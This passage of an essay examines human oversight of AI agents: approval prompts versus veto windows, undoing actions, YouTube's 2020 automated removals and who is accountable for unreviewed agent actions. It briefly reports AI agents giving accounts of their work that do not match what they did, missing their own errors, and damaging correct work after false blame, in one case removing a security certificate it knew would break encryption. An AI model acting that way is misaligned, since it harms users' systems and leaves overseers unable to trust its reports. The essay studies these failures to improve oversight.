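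For a second group of 44 people, a model approved 8 harmless actions and left 10 for the person to decide, including all 7 overreaching ones. These people spent longer on each prompt than the first group, about 12 seconds on average compared with 8, but they approved 46 percent of the overreaching actions, compared with 40 percent in the first group. The difference in approval rates could easily be chance, but the shorter list didn't visibly help. A shorter list might matter more after several hours than in a study that took about 11 minutes.

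The remaining 35 participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the action came up, and then approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan cautions that the study can't show why this rate was so high. Some of these participants joined after random assignment had ended, although the group blocked less overreach in the original random sample too.

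Before the simulated day, participants had said how they wanted the assistant to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, someone in this group had answered "never" for an overreaching action and was later asked whether to approve it. In 24 of those cases, they approved it. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or clicked without remembering their earlier answer. A refusal recorded in advance would have blocked the action either way, whereas a veto window would have required them to object again in time.

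People in all three groups said they felt highly in control, including those who let the most overreach through. So a company can't tell whether its veto window works by asking users whether they feel in control.

### Objecting to the right actions

Besides failing to object when they should, people can also object too much. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews evidence that both lay people and public servants tend to override algorithms in ways that make the results worse. Explaining the algorithm doesn't seem to fix this.

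Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, measured the effect at a Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines, where an AI system decides how much of each product to restock. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules. Some couldn't change the system's decisions, some could change them freely, and some could reduce the quantity of at most two products per machine.

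| Rule for workers | Inventory, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95 percent lower | 1.19 percent lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28 percent lower | No harm |

Workers who could override the system freely cut stock that customers would have bought. When their overrides were limited, they chose their objections better and kept about two-thirds of the inventory reduction without losing sales. Experienced workers gained the most from the limit, so some of them evidently had information the system lacked.

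This is the best field evidence on objections to automated decisions that take effect unless someone objects, so it is more relevant to a veto window than most studies of approval. But it doesn't test a deadline, and limiting objections would be reckless where one missed objection could empty a bank account. A bad restocking decision leads to a few unsold drinks or a customer who buys something else. For an agent with more serious powers, it would be safer to let people object as often as they like and check afterwards which objections were right.

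People can sometimes tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff on a child-maltreatment hotline who used a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed an incorrect score, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

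The hotline staff could presumably compare the score with what they knew about the family, but the pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulation had to rely on poor feedback from the automation they were supposed to check. If that explains the difference, an engineer will object more reliably when she can see the server logs herself than when she has only the agent's message.

### What weak approval does and doesn't justify

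If people refuse only 14 percent of dangerous commands, an approval gate provides much less protection than its designers hoped, and a company loses less protection by removing it. But this doesn't show that a veto window would do better, because the same inattentive person would read the same message and could also miss the deadline to object.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 dangerous commands, and the user reads half of them before the window to object closes. Suppose she refuses 13.6 percent of those, the same rate as Anthropic's testers.

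| Arrangement | Dangerous commands carried out |
|---|---|
| Approval gate that waits until she answers every request | 864 |
| Approval gate that cancels requests she doesn't answer in time | 432 |
| Veto window | 932 |

The veto window is only slightly worse than a gate that waits for her, because she approves nearly everything when she gets back to her desk. The veto window lets through more than twice as many dangerous commands as a gate that cancels unanswered requests. That gate stops 568 dangerous commands, 500 of them because nobody answered, so most of its protection doesn't depend on her judgment. It would also cancel half of the harmless commands, which is a serious drawback if the agent proposes thousands of them.

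The example assumes that she recognises the same share of dangerous commands under either arrangement, which nobody has established. A veto window might improve her judgment, because she no longer has to press "yes" dozens of times a day and can save her attention for odd requests. It might also make her judgment worse, because nothing forces her to open the message, and she may feel she needs a good reason to stop something about to happen. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions but didn't test one.

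Evidence that approval prompts are a weak safeguard does not show that later review works either. A later reviewer has the advantage of seeing what a command did, but a person who misses a dangerous command in a prompt may also miss it in a log of 200 commands the next morning.

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that randomly assigns people to an approval gate or a veto window and plants one dangerous command in each session. They would count how many planted commands the agent carries out and how many harmless ones it delays or cancels. If the gate stopped 13.6 percent of the planted commands and the veto window stopped half that share, about 310 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 620, is far fewer than Anthropic hired to compare approval with its classifier.

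## Can the action be undone, and does the later review happen?

If nobody stops a wrong action in time, the later review is the last human check on it. The reviewer has to look at the action, recognise the mistake and still be able to reverse it. Software can undo many changes in milliseconds, but not what other people did in the meantime.

### What makes an action provisional

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for putting things back exactly as they were:

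- The system recorded the earlier state in full before it acted, or it keeps a version history.
- Whoever wants to reverse the action already has the authority to write the old state back, without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The block at the online shop meets the first two conditions if the agent saved the old network rules. It fails the third because customers tried to log in overnight and gave up. Such an action is at best "compensable" on Waghmare and Sufi's five-class scale, which runs from "no effect" to "irreversible". "Compensable" means that a further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited, known cost.

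They applied the scale to 536 tools that agents can use to operate other software. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they classed only 31 as restorable and 115 as irreversible, in draft labels produced with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, and agreed with the draft on about half. Nearly all his changes made the rating more severe. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft classed as restorable, but he rated only two tools in the sample that way.

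By contrast, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8 percent of agent actions appear irreversible, in a sample of nearly a million. The two figures are compatible, because Anthropic counted tool uses, and agents spend much of their time reading files and editing code. Anthropic's model Claude also classified each action in isolation, without data on what followed. If irreversible actions occurred at random at this rate, a job with 200 actions would have an 80 percent chance of including at least one, but they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers' emails.

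Neither figure shows how often people succeed when they try to undo an action. There is little research on this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

### Undo and damage confinement

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of letting an agent act and then judging the result, which they called "post-facto validation". They argue that checking what an action produced is often much easier for people than checking the action beforehand, because code is hard to understand. A user may not know what a 40-line script will do to her photo folder, but she can open the folder afterwards and look.

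Since the script might also delete the photos, Patil and colleagues add two safeguards. The first is undo, which works by keeping earlier versions or saving a copy before the system changes something, such as storing an email locally before deleting it. To limit storage, the system can save one checkpoint for a group of actions.

One proposal for actions that can't be undone is damage confinement, which limits how much harm the agent can do. A user might let the agent read her email but not send any. She might accept the risk that it sends a pizza to the wrong address, but not give it access to her bank account.

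One of their examples of undo is deleting a Slack message that the agent sent. If a colleague has already read the message, deleting it doesn't meet Waghmare and Sufi's third condition. Damage confinement is more dependable here, but somebody has to set the limits before the agent acts, so post-facto validation still depends on deciding in advance which mistakes the user can tolerate.

### Compensating for completed steps

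Database designers faced a similar problem decades earlier. A long job that runs as a single transaction can lock other users out of the data until it finishes. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into a saga, a series of steps that take effect one at a time. Each step has a compensating step meant to undo it. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating steps for everything it has completed, starting with the most recent.

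Suppose an agent plans a customer event overnight. It reserves a room, orders catering for that room and emails the guests. In the morning a reviewer rejects the plan, so the agent emails a correction, cancels the catering and then cancels the room. The order matters because if the agent gave up the room first and then failed to cancel the catering, the food would arrive at a room the company no longer had.

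*POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems that use this idea. SagaLLM writes the compensating steps while it plans the job, and STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions that a separate agent can reverse. Both start the reversal when the software detects a problem. With provisional action by default, the reversal starts only when a reviewer rejects the action, even though every step may have worked as intended.

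Compensation also has limits that better planning can't remove. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, point out that once an email is sent, the sender can only follow it with a correction, and that cancelling a ticket may incur a fee. Their proof that an agent can't avoid such consequences once it has acted follows almost directly from their definitions, but they give sound practical advice to build tools that support reversal and leave irreversible steps until last. In the example, the agent could wait until after the morning review to email the guests.

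A reviewer who finds a mistake can also keep the part of the night's work that came before it. Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the user's new wishes and redoes the work from there. In tests with simulated tools, the results were about as good as starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps.

### How long is there to undo it?

Many actions can be undone only for a limited time. In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose that online services report this limit. Each service would offer an "undo" routine and return an "undo context" with its response, stating the conditions for using the routine. A service that calls others would combine their conditions, for instance by passing on the earliest deadline.

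Suppose an agent orders a spare part at 2:15 a.m. The bank can cancel the payment until 5 p.m., but the warehouse packs the part at 4:15 a.m. and won't take it back after that. The whole order can therefore be undone only until 4:15 a.m., so a review at 9 a.m. is too late.

Under the proposal, the undo context arrives with the service's response, after the agent has acted. But a system that acts without an answer needs to know the undo deadline beforehand to decide whether it may do so. Services would therefore have to publish their conditions in advance. Waghmare and Sufi's registry allows this, since an entry can list an undo window along with the tool's class.

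Gyawali and colleagues compare two ways to make an agent's changes to files on the user's own computer reversible. The system can keep the changes in a separate layer, hidden from other programs until the user accepts them, or it can change the real files and store the old versions. They prefer the second, because the user can work with the changed files and still undo the changes much later. But other people and programs can then build on a mistake before the user undoes it.

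*Cordon* (2026) describes a system closer to the first approach. The system stages an agent's changes so that it can discard them, with a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds in 15 trials. Staging works well for a draft report but would be useless for blocking an attack, because the block would not take effect while it was staged.

Storing old versions also takes disk space. Gyawali and colleagues suggest that the system could automatically discard the oldest ones when space runs short. The time available to undo an action would then depend on how much the agent did afterward. If the agent made many changes overnight, the system could delete the version that the reviewer needs in the morning.

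### When the undo does the damage

Restoring an earlier state can also destroy good work that someone did afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small scripted cases:

| What the agent did | What a colleague did next | What a simple undo did |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a file | Edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's edit |
| Saved a change in Git, a version-control system | Saved another change | Removed the colleague's change from the branch and left the agent's |
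| Created a database table | Added a row | Deleted the row with the table |

In the database case, the restored state looked exactly like the state before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two would have reported success. Merging the versions of the file worked better. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, as long as they had changed different paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. The cases show that these losses can happen, but not how often they do.

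*Always-On Agents* warns that rolling back the agent itself could also cause it to send a payment twice. After restarting from a checkpoint, the agent may word its requests slightly differently, and outside services may treat them as new. The system should therefore keep its record of payments separate from the state it rolls back.

The reviewer may also wrongly conclude that the action was a mistake. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which a later message falsely blamed the agent's correct work for a problem. The worst model damaged correct work in 60 percent of runs. In one task, an agent recognised that removing a security certificate would disable a website's encrypted connections, but removed it anyway.

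The agents in these tasks could not check the accusation, so the figure probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary work. It is still a good reason for a reviewer to restore a saved version herself, or to ask the agent for evidence first, instead of telling the agent it made a mistake and letting it decide how to fix it.

### A setting, an alert and a truck

An action can be perfectly reversible while its consequences are not. Suppose an agent manages alerts for a warehouse that ships chilled food:

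| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:10 a.m. | After several false alarms, the agent proposes raising the alert threshold for a cold room from 5°C to 8°C |
| 2:15 a.m. | Nobody has answered, so the agent changes the threshold |
| 3:40 a.m. | A cooling unit fails and the room warms to 7°C, but no alert goes out |
| 6:00 a.m. | A truck leaves with the food |
| 9:00 a.m. | An engineer reviews the change and restores the 5°C threshold |

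HiveMQ gives adjusting an alert threshold as an example of a reversible change, and the engineer can restore the setting in a few seconds. But the dispatcher took the absence of an alert to mean that the food was cold, so restoring the setting would have helped only before the truck left at 6 a.m.

A chain of undo contexts wouldn't have revealed this deadline, because such a chain combines the limits of services that call one another. The alert software never called the shipping department, and the only connection between them was an alert that didn't go out.

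The engineer should therefore restore the setting, apply the old threshold to the temperatures recorded since 2:15, which would reveal the missed alert, and then call the truck back. It would be easier to hold shipments from any room whose threshold has changed since the last review. A few late deliveries are worth accepting to keep the action provisional until someone checks it.

### Mistakes that cause no error

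In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) objects to relying on later checks because they miss *silent failures*, where an action appears to succeed but does the wrong thing. A system that rolls back when it detects an error won't undo such an action, because the action raises no error.

Althoubi demonstrated this with edits to program code. Some agents specify an edit by line number, such as "replace lines 40 to 52". If someone has since added a line above, the edit overwrites the wrong code. In tests with a one-line shift, such edits silently corrupted 99.1 percent of files. Edits that quoted the code to replace and required an exact match never did. If the software couldn't find the quoted code, it reported an error and the agent could try again.

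Althoubi proposes checking each action automatically before it takes effect and refusing doubtful ones. One such check let through a single silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it correctly applied only 51 percent of edits to files that had changed, compared with 98 percent for a looser method. A similar check for commands caught 95.8 percent of invalid ones but also flagged 10 percent of valid ones. It typically took less than 3 milliseconds, so a system could run it within the shortest response window, even when nobody is awake.

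This argues strongly for adding such checks, but less strongly against later review. A reviewer who compares the file before and after the edit can see that the agent replaced the wrong lines, without waiting for an error message. As Althoubi acknowledges, an automatic check tests only whether the software can carry out the action as written. Raising the cold room's threshold to 8°C would pass. Althoubi also created the mistakes artificially, so the results don't show how many of an agent's real mistakes the checks would catch.

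### Do reviewers recognise mistakes?

Patil and colleagues' claim that results are easier to judge than proposals seems right for a photo folder but is less convincing when the result is a number. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 people to complete tasks with a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 12 attempts that ran to completion, 10 ended with a wrong answer. A user can't tell that such an answer is wrong by looking at it, and checking it means looking up the prices and redoing much of the work.

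The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but it suggests that a clearer report can also make a wrong result more persuasive. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's approach was reasonable.

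Reviewers should also be wary of the agent's description of its work. In the user study in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent said it had done and what it did. Participants typically looked at the final screenshot first and went through the earlier steps only if something seemed wrong. At the cold room, the final screen would have shown a threshold of 8°C, as the agent intended.

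Models can do some of the reviewing, but they miss many errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that command-line agents almost always checked their own results but missed nearly four in ten wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72 percent of failed runs, evidence of the mistake appeared before the failure. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on it. The study favours independent judges and fresh checks of the system's actual state, which would have covered most of the failures.

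Small losses at each stage of a review add up. At the shop, acting on silence was worthwhile only if reviewers reversed more than about 64 percent of wrong blocks. If they look at 90 percent of the blocks, recognise 80 percent of the wrong ones and get to 90 percent of those in time, they reverse 65 percent, which is barely enough.

### YouTube without most of its reviewers

The largest test of acting first and reviewing later came in spring 2020, when the pandemic kept many of YouTube's human reviewers at home. On 16 March, the company warned users in a notice on its help pages that it would rely more on software and might remove some videos by mistake (YouTube, 2021). The software removed videos without waiting for human approval, so this was autonomy with later review. In most cases, that review happened only if the video's owner appealed.

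From April to June, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, 95 percent of which its software detected first, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes this as the most the company had ever removed in a quarter. The table combines these figures with others from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

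| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About half as many | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

YouTube had expected more mistakes. It preferred removing too much to leaving harmful videos up, so for sensitive subjects such as violent extremism and child safety it "accepted a lower level of accuracy", according to The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* reports that YouTube gave no strikes (penalties against an account) for videos that no person had reviewed. This is a good example of damage confinement, since a wrongly removed video didn't also put its owner's channel at risk.

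Removals and appeals both roughly doubled, so owners appealed about 3 percent of removals in each quarter. The drop in accuracy showed up only in the share of appeals that succeeded. A company that tracks only complaints per action could therefore miss a serious decline in its system's accuracy.

#### The mistakes nobody contests

The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4 percent of all removals, but this isn't YouTube's error rate, because owners didn't appeal 11.1 million of the removals. If 1 percent of those were mistakes, YouTube wrongly removed another 111,000 videos, and if 10 percent were, another 1.1 million.

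The success rate of appeals doesn't show how many uncontested removals were mistakes either, because the people who appeal are not a random group. A spammer with a thousand deleted videos is unlikely to appeal, which would make mistakes rarer among uncontested removals than among contested ones. But some owners with a good case have abandoned their accounts, don't know that they can appeal, or don't think an old holiday video is worth the trouble. At the online shop, a customer who can't log in at night may buy from a competitor instead of appealing.

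To estimate the number of these mistakes, a company has to check a random sample of the actions that nobody contested. Suppose experts reviewed 1,000 of YouTube's uncontested removals and found 50 mistakes. The true rate would then probably be between 3.8 and 6.5 percent, or about 420,000 to 720,000 videos. If the experts judged correctly, YouTube would learn more about the total number of mistakes from these 1,000 reviews than from all 325,000 appeals. The experts would probably judge more independently if they didn't know what the software had decided.

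Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, other than small ones, to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. They must also report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A platform can count complaints and reversals from its complaints system, but it needs something like a random sample of decisions to estimate the error rate.

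### When nobody reviews the action either

If the review doesn't happen, the action can either stay in force until someone reverses it or end under an expiry rule. The British Parliament uses both methods for statutory instruments, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act.

| | Negative procedure | Made affirmative procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rule take effect before a vote? | Yes | Yes |
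| What if Parliament doesn't vote? | The rule stays in force | The rule lapses after a set period, often 28 or 40 days |
| Who has to get a vote? | Those who oppose the rule | The government |
| Equivalent at the online shop | The block stays until an engineer lifts it | The block ends after 24 hours unless an engineer confirms it |

Under the negative procedure, either House can normally annul a rule within 40 days, but the government controls most of the time for debate in the Commons. The Commons last annulled a rule this way in 1979, and the Lords in 2000. Ministers may avoid making rules that Parliament would reject, so the rarity of annulments doesn't prove that members failed to examine the other rules. But nobody can tell from the absence of a vote whether members approved of a rule or never read it. Similarly, if an AI agent's unreviewed actions stay in force, nobody can tell from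 its log whether a person approved an action or never looked at it.

The made affirmative procedure requires a decision, but it can come late. England's first Covid lockdown rules took effect on 26 March 2020, just after Parliament had gone into recess. They would lapse after 28 days without approval, but days in a long recess didn't count. The Commons approved them on 4 May, more than five weeks after they had closed shops and confined people to their homes. If a company counted only staffed days towards an expiry date, wrong actions would also stay in force for longer.

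Whether it is cheaper to let unreviewed actions stand or expire depends on the cost of ending a correct one early. Suppose nobody reviews 20 of the shop's blocks, one of which is wrong. If the blocks stay, the wrong one costs the shop $10,000, as before. If they expire after 24 hours, it costs perhaps $1,000, but the 19 correct blocks end too. Expiry is then cheaper if ending a correct block early costs less than $9,000/19, or about $470, on average. That seems likely if most attacks stop within a day, but expiry would be a bad rule for a block that keeps a former employee out of the company's accounts.

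An expiry rule also needs a limit on renewals. If the shop's block ends at 2:15 the next night and the logins continue, the agent could send another request, wait five minutes and block the same addresses again. It could keep them out for months this way, with a five-minute gap each night, without a person ever deciding to. After the first expiry, the agent should need a person's explicit approval to repeat the action.

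Expiry can end only actions that continue, such as a block, a permission or a changed threshold, not a sent email or a completed payment. Even then, it affects only what happens afterwards. When Parliament annuls a rule under the negative procedure, anything officials have already done under it remains valid. If the cold room's new threshold had expired at 9 a.m., the old setting would have returned automatically, but the truck would already have left at six.

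## Who answers for an action that nobody approved?

Suppose nobody called back the truck that left the warehouse at six. Shops sold the food, and twelve customers fell ill. The company then discovered that its agent had raised the cold room's alert threshold at 2:15 a.m., five minutes after sending a request that the on-call engineer never answered. The engineer, the manager who drew up the night rota, the operations director who configured the agent, and the vendor that supplied the platform could each have prevented this. In this invented case, the platform works like HiveMQ's, so unanswered actions go ahead after five minutes unless the customer changes the setting.

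"Answering for" an action can mean owing an explanation of one's intentions and beliefs, or being a fair target of reactions such as resentment or praise, a distinction Matthias (2004) draws in *The responsibility gap*. The director might owe the customers an explanation and turn out to have a good one. Either way, Matthias thinks it is fair to hold someone responsible only if she had control, meaning she knew the particular facts and could choose freely among suitable alternatives.

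### The engineer who didn't answer

Nobody pressed "no" at 2:14 a.m., and the engineer's silence matters only because she was on call and the company was relying on her. Even so, her silence was a decision only if she also knew there was something to decide.

| What happened at 2:10 | Did she decide to let the change through? | What she answers for |
|---|---|---|
| The message never reached her phone | No | Nothing |
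| It arrived, but she slept through an ordinary email alert | No | Nothing, unless she had agreed to wake for emails |
| She had switched off her phone while on call | No | Switching it off |
| She read the message, thought 8°C was too high, and went back to sleep | Yes | Letting through a change she thought was wrong |
| She read the message and thought the change was fine | Yes | Her judgment, as far as the message allowed her to judge |

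The case in the first row is more likely than it sounds. According to HiveMQ's *Respond to a Feedback Request*, a pending request appears in a banner on the agent's page and adds to a count on the list of agents. The platform has no separate inbox and sends no browser notifications. It sends emails only if someone has turned them on for the agent's network. If nobody at the warehouse had turned them on, an engineer at home could have learned of the request only by logging in.

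In the last row, the engineer's silence is some evidence that the action was sound. Baum and Laux say that deliberately letting an action pass "certifies the output", since a watchful engineer would have stopped a defective one. If the agent had proposed 80°C instead of 8°C, an engineer reading her messages would have pressed "no".

An unread notice fails this test. The sleeping engineer would have let 80°C through as readily as 8°C. Her silence would have been the same whatever the agent proposed, so it isn't evidence in favor of the actual proposal.

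Even an engineer who reads the message vouches only for what she can check. If the message mentioned the false alarms and the new threshold, but not that a truck would leave three hours before the morning review, she approved of the threshold without knowing about the risk to the shipment.

Pressing "yes" would not have changed the outcome, but it would have left evidence that somebody had considered the change. A company that wants a person to vouch for its agent's actions therefore has to ask someone to approve them, and accept that nobody has vouched for the ones left unapproved.

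### Why she may get the blame anyway

Everyone will still ask the engineer first. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

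One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and newspapers reported that human error was mainly to blame. But the control room had no direct indicator for a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe that clogged that night.

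The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is closer to the cold room. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they put the aircraft into a stall from which they didn't recover. Elish points out that certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The software therefore meets its standard even if the handover goes badly, and only the pilot can be found at fault.

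The same reasoning can apply to a response window. The platform sent its request, waited the full five minutes and applied the configured default. Each part of the software worked as specified, so an investigator who looks only for malfunctions will find just one irregularity, that the engineer didn't respond.

Elish doesn't claim that operators are always innocent. She discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Yet within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Police later said the driver had been streaming a television show. The driver may well have deserved some of the blame, but that doesn't explain why Uber should have had so little.

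People do not always blame the operator. They blamed the manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that in the 1980s gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Elish suggests this was because the technician had no way to see the fault and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced them to the software.

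A few famous accidents can't show how often operators are wrongly blamed, but the comparison suggests that the engineer would be protected by company records showing that the message never reached her. She would then be in the same position as the Therac-25 technician. The company should also check the agent's settings before it names anyone responsible, because early accounts of an accident tend to start with whoever was closest to it.

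### Has anyone decided?

If the engineer isn't to blame, perhaps nobody is. Matthias made roughly this argument about machines that learn. Normally, a machine's operator is responsible for what it does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it is faulty.

Learning machines don't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift's owner didn't command this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be held responsible, and calls this a *responsibility gap*.

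The cold-room agent partly fits his description. Neither the vendor nor the warehouse could have predicted that it would propose 8°C that night. But the proposal could do harm only because a rule put unanswered proposals into effect. That rule was written in advance, not learned, and it worked the same way every night. In Matthias's terms the rule was an ordinary candle, so the gap covers the proposal at most.

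Whoever sets the default has therefore decided in advance for every request that goes unanswered, and can be held to that decision. Baum and Laux don't make this argument, but their idea of *anticipatory* oversight comes close. Before a system acts, a person sets limits on what it may do, then revises them after seeing how it behaves. They count this as oversight only if the person can revisit the choice while the system is in use. The operations director's choice meets that condition, because the director could have changed the timeout on any working day.

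Matthias would probably object that the director didn't know the particular facts. If the agent makes 400 unanswered changes a year and 5 percent are wrong, the director could foresee about 20 wrong changes, but not which ones. Matthias doesn't accept statistics as an answer to who is responsible. He says that even if 97 percent of lifts run almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors.

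This objection is a good reason not to blame the director for the choice of 8°C, which wasn't his. But he did choose to let changes to a food-safety alarm take effect unread, and he had the facts he needed to make that choice. He knew what the alarm was for, when the trucks left and when the engineers started work. He has to explain that choice whatever the agent later proposed.

Whether he also deserves blame depends on the explanation. If he had limited unanswered changes to one degree, had someone check a sample of them each month, and scheduled the review before the first truck, he might have a good defence even if someone still fell ill. If he let the agent carry out any proposal, he knew even less about what it would do, but that is hardly an excuse, because he left the default so broad.

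#### A default that nobody chose

The director may never have touched the timeout settings, because HiveMQ provides defaults that a busy customer could leave unchanged. In that case, he seems to have been silent too, and it seems unfair to treat his silence as a decision after excusing the engineer's.

But the engineer had five minutes in the middle of the night, while the director had weeks. Configuring the agent was also the director's job, and the settings were in the same part of the software where he put the agent under supervision. His leaving a setting alone was therefore much closer to choosing it.

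The question is less close if the vendor's instructions are unclear, as HiveMQ's are. Its guide to setting up oversight says that an action in the Supervised lane waits for a reply. Its guide to answering requests says that a supervised action "runs immediately" and that the agent asks only to learn from the answer. Depending on which page he read, a director would think the engineer had either five minutes to object or no time at all. It would be unfair to hold him responsible for a rule that the vendor described in two incompatible ways.

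The vendor could also have done better by making waiting the default, or by requiring customers to choose a timeout action before starting a supervised agent. It knew nothing about this warehouse or its trucks, so it had less reason than the director to foresee this accident, but more reason to foresee that some customers would never open the settings. A vendor that changes a default after customers have set up their systems, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's question timer, takes on more of the responsibility, because customers can't have accepted a rule they haven't heard of.

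#### The rota

The manager, who did not set the threshold or the timeout, decided that one engineer would cover the nights after working a full day. Suppose the agent sent 200 requests at night over three months and the engineer opened 14 of them in time. Anyone who saw those numbers would know that 93 percent of the requests had no real chance of meeting an objection. The manager could have added a second engineer, moved the morning review to 5:30, or asked the director to switch the agent off overnight.

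If nobody told the manager that the agent depended on the on-call engineer, the director has to answer for that. If the manager asked for a second engineer and the finance department refused, the finance department has to answer for the refusal. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users now carry almost all of the burden of overseeing AI agents, and that developers and employers should share it. They want employers to rotate overseers, give them breaks and drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

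When so many people are involved, each can blame someone else. The engineer blames the rota, the manager blames the timeout, the director blames the preset, and the vendor says any customer could have changed it. All of them may be partly right. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, and Elish lists it among the barriers to accountability for computer systems. A company can reduce the problem by naming one person to answer for each timeout default before the agent starts work, so that person knows in advance that they will have to explain what happened.

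### A supervisor on paper

The food-safety officer would probably not have let an agent raise alarm thresholds at night on its own. But the director could say that an engineer supervised every change, and that sounded acceptable. Ben Green warns of this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, but that the policies still make flawed systems look legitimate. Vendors and agencies can then shift accountability for harm onto junior staff.

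Green and Elish describe two stages of the same process. Before the accident, the sleeping engineer made it easier to get the agent approved, and afterwards she can be blamed.

Green would require a government agency to justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm and to show that its planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after a public review had approved its case. A company could do something similar on a smaller scale. Before the agent first ran unattended overnight, the director would have to show the food-safety officer how many overnight requests the engineer opened in time. If the engineer had opened 14 of 200, the director would have to call the agent autonomous and defend its use on that basis.

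The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general standard in 2018. They set two conditions for *meaningful human control*, which Baum and Laux recommend as a complement to their own, purely causal definitions:

- *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

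The cold-room default fails the tracking condition. The company set the threshold at 5°C to keep food from spoiling, and five minutes of silence have no bearing on that. A better default would let the agent lower the threshold, but never raise it, without an answer, because lowering it by mistake causes more false alarms, while raising it by mistake can prevent a real one.

The tracing condition holds if the director understood the default and accepted it. He can then answer for the system, even though it was poorly controlled. If nobody ever looked at the setting, tracing fails as well. That could also be called a responsibility gap, but it has nothing to do with machine learning. The company created it by not putting anyone in charge of the default, and could quickly close it by assigning someone.

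### What the log has to record

Assigning responsibility depends on finding out what happened, and a badly designed log can make that impossible. If the software records "approved" when a request times out, the log will falsely show that someone made the decision. An investigator will then ask the engineer why she approved 8°C, and she will have to prove that she was asleep at the time.

GDP Labs' *Agent Approval Log* gives timeouts their own status, separate from approvals, rejections and skipped reviews. HiveMQ also records that a request timed out. For requests that people do answer, Fruxon's *Records the human decision and reopens the parent task for worker resume* describes software that takes the responder's identity from their login instead of the contents of the reply, so the log names the person who actually responded.

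A status of "timeout" still doesn't show whether the engineer had a chance to object or who decided that her silence would be enough. The log needs at least the fields below, shown with a sample entry for the cold room.

| Field | Sample entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
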